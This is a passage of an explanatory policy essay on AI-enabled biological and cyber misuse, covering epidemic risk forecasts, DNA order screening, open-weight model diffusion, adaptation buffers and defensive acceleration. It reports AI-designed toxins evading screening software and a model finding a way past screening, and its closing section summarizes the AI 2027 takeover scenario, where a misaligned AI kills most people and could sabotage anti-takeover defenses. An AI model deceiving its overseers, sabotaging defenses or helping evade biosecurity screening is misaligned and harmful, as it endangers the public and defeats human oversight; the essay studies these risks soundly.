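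Developers' latest reports mostly concern knowledge and planning. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model scored higher than any earlier one on three of four knowledge tests and did well working as an agent on biological software. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

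Reflection's comparison is useful for deciding whether to release one model, but it can't show whether the risk is rising. If each new model gives novices 20% more help than the last, ten releases multiply that help about sixfold, even though no single release looks alarming.

Trials with novices can also miss the people who would benefit most. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. AI might therefore help such a person in the laboratory well before it helps a beginner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

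### An epidemic forecast that rises and falls

The closest thing to a hazard curve in this field comes from expert judgment. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) how likely humans are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then revised their answers, assuming that AI had certain abilities or that society had certain safeguards.

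The yearly figures below are the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The last column shows each figure compounded over ten years, assuming the conditions of 2028 last throughout.

| Conditions | Chance in 2028 | Chance over ten such years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
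| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

In the last row, AI companies keep their best models' parameters private and prevent users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the row above.

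These forecasts suggest the size of a temporary rise in risk but not its duration, which depends on how long the safeguards lag behind the capability. If half of non-experts gained this ability four years before the safeguards arrived, the chance of an epidemic during those years would be 4.9%, compared with 1.6% if the safeguards were in place from the start.

One of the conditions was met almost at once. Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a yearly risk of about 1.5%.

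In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology while the Active Site trial was under way or awaiting publication. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the test and the definition now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The panels differ, so the two figures don't show a trend, but the absence of a fivefold jump suggests that the first panel had treated a high test score as a sign of practical help.

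The second panel also expected AI to give more practical help than it did in the trial. Its median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would answer the questions and overestimated how much the answers would help. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. This is the kind of fall described earlier, in which forecasters learn something but the world does not become safer.

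Forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk below 0.005% and another quarter put it above 1%. They agreed more on what would change their minds. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They expected success rates with AI of only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, which implies a slow increase in risk.

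A separate model gives similar results. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario where AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. But the model also relies partly on expert judgment, so it only weakly confirms the survey.

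None of these figures is the risk of catastrophe. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, and GovAI's numbers imply an average of some 1.4 million deaths per attack. If one such epidemic in a hundred became a catastrophe, a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic would mean a 0.015% yearly risk of catastrophe, far below the 2% in the running example. One in a hundred is an arbitrary figure, and AI could also change the true share, because help for experts could make the worst attacks deadlier, while help for novices mainly makes attacks more frequent.

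### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before shipping, a supplier can compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Much of the optimism in the forecast depends on this screening, because an attacker who gets good advice from AI still needs physical material.

The technology for screening has existed for many years, but the government and industry have been slow to set rules for it. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and the industry updated its own standards in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a history from RAND. In 2023 the government revised the guidance and made screening a condition of federal funding. A 2025 executive order withdrew that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

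On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a replacement, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, seventeen years after the first guidance. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

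The rules still do not cover private buyers. Suppliers that serve both covered and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that careful suppliers turn away revenue that careless ones may win. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills are pending in both chambers.

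An attacker might also order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

Partial screening protects less than the percentages suggest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% of suppliers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each had a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, they would stop about 72% of dangerous orders sent to randomly chosen suppliers. But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want disclosures to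 leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

AI may also make the screening software less effective. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers used AI to redesign known toxins so that they no longer closely resembled the originals, and the software missed many of the designs. After developers patched it, the software caught most of them but not all, according to *Bioweapons*, from the summary site EA Crux Project. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so they didn't show that the redesigned proteins would still be harmful. Toxins also can't spread from person to person, so missing one is much less dangerous than missing a contagious virus. Still, the study showed that a list of known threats is a weak defense against new designs, and that defenders can repair screening software much faster than governments can require its use.

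DNA screening will need further fixes. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could identify a way past certain screening systems, though it would be inconvenient in practice. Monrad and colleagues say that advances in AI agents and laboratory methods have already forced them to change their strategy, including by working on screening shorter pieces of DNA. They admit that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. As far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop machines.

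Screening is therefore likely to reduce the risk most if it starts soon. The 0.4% forecast assumed that major economies would legally require screening, which is stricter than the 2027 US policy, and that companies would keep their models' parameters private, which not all developers do.

### Detecting an outbreak and slowing it

Once a pathogen is spreading, early detection leaves far fewer people to isolate and treat. Routine genetic sequencing of wastewater and patient samples could find a new pathogen before doctors recognize a pattern, and AI can help analyze the data. Homeland Security Newswire mentions a startup, Radical Numerics, that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

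In the United States, much of this is still a plan. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a nationwide monitoring system with legal deadlines for detection and a dedicated fund to pay for it over several years. It also recommends that the government turn a research program for recognizing engineered organisms into a permanent service. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, concludes that the country isn't fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. Better attribution could deter a government that fears retaliation, but it would do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to survive.

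Some measures do have funding or legal force. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Its tasks include speeding up work on vaccines and preventing AI from helping to build weapons. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This rule is also relevant to the epidemic forecasts, because the later survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused.

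Designing vaccines faster would save little time on its own. In January 2020, Moderna settled on a design for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Most of that time went into trials and manufacturing, so instant design by AI would have saved only a few days. AI may also shorten trials and manufacturing, for example by picking better candidates or by helping to prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. But immune responses and side effects take time to appear in trials, and factories need equipment and trained staff.

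Even a vaccine that took only 100 days would come too late to contain a fast outbreak unless other measures slowed the spread. If infections doubled every five days, they would double 20 times in that period, and one infection would become about a million. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one infection would become 32.

Protective equipment and clean indoor air can do this even when no one knows what the pathogen is. A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters out particles, whatever virus they carry. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles from a room, and ultraviolet light can inactivate many kinds of microbes. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If respirators prevent half of these infections and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks.

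If each case would normally infect ten other people, the same measures reduce that to 2.5, so the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly. The measures also don't stop infections spread through food, water or insects.

How quickly these defenses work depends almost entirely on preparation. Health authorities can hand out stockpiled respirators within days, but if they have to order them during a pandemic, they compete with every other country for the same factories' output. Fitting filters or ultraviolet lamps in a country's schools, offices and hospitals would probably take years. That work mainly needs money and electricians, so AI can't do much to speed it up.

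### Whether biology favors attackers for longer

One argument that AI raises biological risk is that attackers can keep designing new pathogens, whereas a finished piece of software has a limited number of flaws. Better AI could speed up this work while defenders still have to wait for trials and manufacturing.

An attacker's physical work might also get easier. Some companies run experiments for customers, and automated laboratories can carry out instructions sent over the internet. Monrad and colleagues have started a program to secure such services. If AI agents could order laboratory work without effective checks, a lack of laboratory skill would no longer stop a beginner. The Active Site trial didn't test this, because its participants had to do everything themselves.

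At present, though, physical work holds back biological attackers more than it does hackers. A hacker can test an attack thousands of times a day on a copy of the target, while someone working with living material may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, and often won't know why. A biological attacker also has no safe way to test whether a pathogen will spread among people. These obstacles give defenders a margin of safety that software companies have largely lost, though it may shrink quickly if automated laboratories become common.

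The reply for the longer run is that physical defenses could stop a whole class of attacks at once, which is one of the conditions for growing investment to favor defense. A redesigned airborne virus, for example, still has to travel through the air. This seems right for airborne diseases, which are among the most likely to kill a large share of humanity because people can't easily avoid breathing shared air. But defenders still have to build these protections, and as long as most buildings lack them, whoever moves first has the advantage.

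The incentive to spend on defense is weaker in biology than in software. Companies suffer break-ins every week, so they have a constant reason to spend on security, whereas a deliberate epidemic may not happen for decades, and the first may also be the worst. Natural disease partly makes up for this, because cleaner air also reduces influenza and colds every winter, which benefits a school or hospital even if no attack ever comes. Screening DNA orders has no such everyday benefit, and suppliers lose sales because of it.

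## How the spread of AI capabilities changes the number of possible attackers

How much protection a society needs also depends on how many people could attack it. A simple model splits the hazard from deliberate misuse into three factors:

Misuse hazard = (people able to attack) × (share of them who try in a year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

Suppose 1,000 people could attempt an attack that would cause a catastrophe, one in 10,000 of them tries in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If AI raises the number of people who could attempt the attack to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the hazard rises a hundredfold, to 10% a year. To bring it back down to 0.1%, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.01%. These numbers, like those in the running example, are illustrative.

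In reality, the other factors would probably change too. People who can attack only with AI's help are likely to be less skilled than those who could already attack without it. If the 99,000 newcomers succeed in only 0.1% of attempts, the hazard rises to about 1.1% a year, an elevenfold increase. Their success rate may not stay this low, because a later model could bring them up to the experts' level.

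Newcomers may also be more willing to attack than experts, who usually have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be readier than governments to attack critical infrastructure, because they are less accountable or fear retaliation less. If the newcomers were three times as likely to try as the experts, the hazard in the example would be about 3.1% a year. There is very little data on willingness, so any such estimate is mostly guesswork.

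People who want to cause a catastrophe are probably very rare, but they look for the means to do it. Suppose there are 20 in the world. If a company gives a dangerous model to 100,000 vetted biologists, probably none of the 20 will be among them. If anyone can download the model, all 20 can have it, and it makes little difference whether a million or ten million other people download it. So the hazard would jump when the model becomes public and level off afterwards, instead of growing with the number of users.

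### How a capability reaches more people

AI capabilities spread to more people partly because AI keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which reduces it a hundredfold in a little over three and a half years.

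The cost of running a finished model has fallen at a similar rate. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that performance comparable to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now.

A capability spreads much faster when a developer releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without paying for the training. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the safeguards. The time that open models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how soon a new capability becomes public.

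Several groups measured this lag in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and so did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and the US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), compared general ability. Mozilla based its estimate on METR's time horizons, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose work is summarized in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

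| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability on a fixed index | 2 to 6 months |

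It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities rose from three months in October 2025 to four, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which can make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis comparing public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four months nearly eight.

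A lag in months also doesn't measure how much progress is made in that time. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the open model Kimi K3 is about six months behind. He notes that the lag is shorter than before, but that more progress now happens each month.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, shows how much models a few months apart can differ. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tests of attacks against browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, though, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no active defenders, and an attacker could keep trying against a real target like that. If each attempt independently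 has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

A capability can go from nonexistent to public in a few months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of difficult hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved the first of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by mid-year.

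Some of this catching up may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on attacks. If the stronger model refuses to write attacks, its answers would contain few examples to copy. In that case, safeguards on closed models would also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

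Theft can remove the lag. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of the best models. A government that succeeded would probably keep them to itself, so the theft would add one capable attacker. A public leak would add many more. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request.

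Someone who has a model's parameters may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Attackers can also pay someone else to run a large model. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

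### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the richest developers as well as the poorest. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects, a distinction they take from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

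Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million today, and the cost halves every six and a half months. After a little over three and a half years, a company with $1 million can train one. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. In practice, leaders also raise their spending and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead further.

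Governments have some time before a dangerous capability spreads. The first developers to encounter it are probably few and large, so officials can watch them. Those developers can also use their better models to build defenses before weaker developers catch up.

But a lead is useful for defense only if a better model can stop what a worse one can do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always can. Even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The lead can also disappear when a skill approaches its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending since then has barely improved them. If the skill that an attack requires has such a ceiling, attackers will eventually be as good at it as anyone.

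### The time available to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can restrict access to the most advanced models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters, but can't restrict any given level of capability indefinitely. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

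Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen it by delaying wide release, or by forecasting the capability so that preparation starts earlier. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. The later Active Site trial found that AI gave little practical help in the laboratory, so her warning may have been early, but that would leave more time to stockpile respirators.

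Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defense takes to deploy:

Exposure = deployment time − adaptation buffer (or zero, if the buffer is longer)

If the buffer lasts twelve months and the defense takes eighteen to roll out, society is exposed for six months. In the earlier example with less skilled newcomers, those six months would add about half a percentage point to cumulative risk. If defenders wait six months before they start, exposure doubles to a year. With a buffer of six to seven months, the lag that Barry measured for hacking, society would be exposed for eleven to twelve months even if the rollout began at once.

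The formula treats a defense as useless until the last day of its rollout. If protection spread to targets at a steady rate over the eighteen months, two-thirds of the targets would be safe when the capability became public, and the remaining six months would be equivalent to one month with no protection. This estimate is fair if attackers strike at random, but attackers who can find the unprotected third gain almost as much as if nobody had prepared.

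New capabilities also keep arriving. If a dangerous one appears every year and each leaves society exposed for six months, society is exposed half the time. If each exposure lasts a year or more, the exposed periods overlap or run together, and the hazard never returns to its old level. In the newcomer example, ten years of this would add about 0.10 to the cumulative hazard of a slow handover, a 50% increase on the 0.20 in the original running example.

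A buffer can also be much shorter than the lag between models, because attackers can work backward from a published fix to an attack. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the open model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases of Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Toner adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

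She acknowledges that her proposal is less convincing if AI advances very quickly. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval. She also limits the argument to misuse, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

### What adaptation can change

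Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They divide it into avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or more costly; defense, which makes the use less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. In the three-factor model, avoidance lowers the number of people able to attack or the share who try, and defense lowers the chance of success. Remedy lowers how often a successful attack grows into a catastrophe, which the model leaves out.

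For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defense could mean using AI to find and repair flaws, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and regular drills in restarting the grid. Backup power and drills would help whichever AI model the attackers used, so they don't become outdated when a new one is released.

Adaptation can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend that companies release new models in stages to give society more time to adapt, and that governments fund preparation before the harm appears. They don't estimate how long any of these measures would take, which makes it hard to apply the exposure formula to a real case. The American record suggests that adopting DNA screening takes well over a decade.

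### When a few willing people are enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes the case in which diffusion outweighs every defense. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Physics happened to make nuclear weapons difficult to build, but nobody knew that in advance.

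The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something forbidden, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon capable of such devastation even if they suffered greatly for it. Suppose everyone on Earth had access to such a weapon and one person in 100 million tried to use it each year. That would be 80 attempts a year, and keeping the yearly chance of devastation at 1% would require stopping all but one attempt in 8,000.

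Bostrom doesn't claim to know that a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. If one does, he thinks the world might need far more effective policing, possibly including surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. But a government that could watch everyone might also take permanent control of the future, which would itself be a catastrophe. Toner objects that strict, permanent restrictions on AI would damage freedom and wouldn't work.

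Supporters of open models argue that wide access equips defenders too. @IT reports that during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, closed models refused to help the staff because of their safeguards, so the staff used a Chinese open model to defend their systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of such releases, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

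Both seem right about the organizations they have in mind. Hugging Face had staff with the skills to use a model during an attack, and many hospitals don't have such staff. The argument for equipping defenders is also much weaker in biology, where a health authority with an excellent model still has to wait for trials and manufacturing.

Preventing a monopoly is a stronger reason for openness, because it applies even where defenders gain little. Bernardi and colleagues list wider distribution of decision-making power, more competition and outside scrutiny among the benefits of open models. The three-factor model leaves out the risk of monopoly. Cutting the number of people with the capability from 100,000 to ten makes misuse by an unknown attacker much less likely, but it gives those ten an advantage over everyone else that they could use to take control. Nobody has worked out how much of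 one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other.

### Buying time with controls

Governments can try to slow the spread of AI capabilities, a middle course between restricting them permanently and releasing them immediately. Export controls on advanced chips make computing power scarcer and more expensive for the countries they target. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that these controls may slow competitors but can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy.

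If the cost of a capability halves every six and a half months, a control that doubles a developer's costs delays that developer by only six and a half months, and one that raises them tenfold delays it by about 22 months. Neither control affects someone who downloads a model that another developer has already trained. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping a person with eight graphics processors in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many developers can build the largest clusters. Chip controls can therefore delay the first appearance of a capability outside the leading countries, and with it the first open release. That delay may be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either already has models about as good at hacking as the best American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year.

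Controlling access to the models themselves works more directly. A developer can keep the parameters private, vet customers or give software defenders early access. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary as AI improves. Such restrictions also hinder legitimate users, as Hugging Face found. A filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, hinders students and medical researchers. Users also sometimes trick closed models into giving forbidden help.

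Controls on physical materials can last longer than controls on AI models, because they don't depend on keeping a model secret. Pilz and colleagues suggest that restricting laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders could still stop an attacker when the necessary knowledge is available to everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation required enormous effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Software attacks require no comparable material, so controls can probably only delay them.

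Delaying attackers' access to a capability is valuable if defenders use the time. In the example with a twelve-month buffer and an eighteen-month rollout, six more months of delay would remove the exposure. If defenders start the rollout only once attackers have the capability, the same delay merely postpones the eighteen months of exposure. A delay of a few months is therefore most useful for defenses already under way, such as patches awaiting installation, and does little for a vaccine factory that nobody has started to build.

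Governments may find even short delays hard to impose. After the White House's threats in July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. Lawfare warns that government review of new models is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer if its standards are unknown and its legal authority is disputed. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models for hacking risks did not yet cover open models, although developers can't take those back once they are released.

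## Building defenses first, and monitoring for misuse

Delaying attackers helps only if someone builds protection in the meantime. The best-known program for building it comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that technology has made life enormously better, but that the profit motive alone won't lead people to choose its safest directions, so they should deliberately speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten. He calls this defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", where the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

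His physical defenses include protection against disease, and infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains break. He divides digital defenses into two kinds by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree if someone broke into a stranger's digital wallet, and defenses against that include secure chips and hardened operating systems. For disputes where they often wouldn't agree, such as one over a misleading news story, he likes Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

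Buterin prefers decentralized protection because he thinks people are more likely to accept a strong protector where attack is easy, and that protector may never give the power back. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. In 2023 he asked his online followers whether they would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist was, but his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

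Buterin's later essay *d/acc* (2025) contrasts the idea with three alternatives. It argues that speeding up everything leaves the world in constant danger wherever attack is easier than defense. Central control fails when the center is the source of the risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that it was airborne. Slowing technology down gives up large benefits and rewards whoever secretly carries on. He grants that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever.

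He still accepts some slowing of AI. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon to build all these defenses. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later.

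It isn't clear whether Vitalik Buterin still believes in slowing AI down. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still if it arrived in thirty. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that Buterin now considers trying to slow AI down hopeless.

### Trusting one careful company

One way to build defenses first is to let a careful company get far ahead and build them for everyone. The writer Scott Alexander defends a version of this called "plan C". Under this plan, companies that care about safety race to widen their lead, pause just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

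In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) uses one of Alexander's older ideas to argue against him. Alexander once praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right. These include logical argument, at least in ideal conditions, but not violence. Racing for a lead works equally well for anyone convinced that they are the good side. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) says that if several companies follow the plan, each may see the others as the danger, and the result is an arms race. According to the article, Buterin instead proposes combining public access to models, defenses spread among many groups, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

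His objection is persuasive against plan C as a rule for everyone, but less so as advice to one company whose rivals will build the same AI anyway. If that company holds back, it stops adding to the race, but the danger from its rivals remains.

The technologist Ramez Naam also wants AI capabilities spread widely. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that broad access is the best way to equip defenders. But he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model could pose a serious extinction risk by itself. In that case, defenders would need AI to help protect them from an AI.

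### When the attacker is the leading AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such a case. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops superhuman AI in 2027 and wrongly believes the AI is safe. In one of the two endings, the AI gains control of the economy and kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons.

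In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, fast warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold, or about 18-fold together. Software developers with tools as good as the attackers' could find flaws in their own code before release, and a person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have help from a slightly weaker AI loyal to them.

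A powerful AI already has a lot to lose, so it may not attack if these defenses give it a good chance of partly failing. This argument holds only if authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security in enough places, the AI can't hack all their defenses at once, and it doesn't dominate public information so completely that nobody wants protection.

Kokotajlo answered in a forum discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that the AIs whose loyalty is in doubt would be the ones building the defenses. In the bad ending, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so humans have no loyal AI adviser. The best AIs have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business. They could openly fund many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, added that they could also deliver poor versions of those few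 projects.

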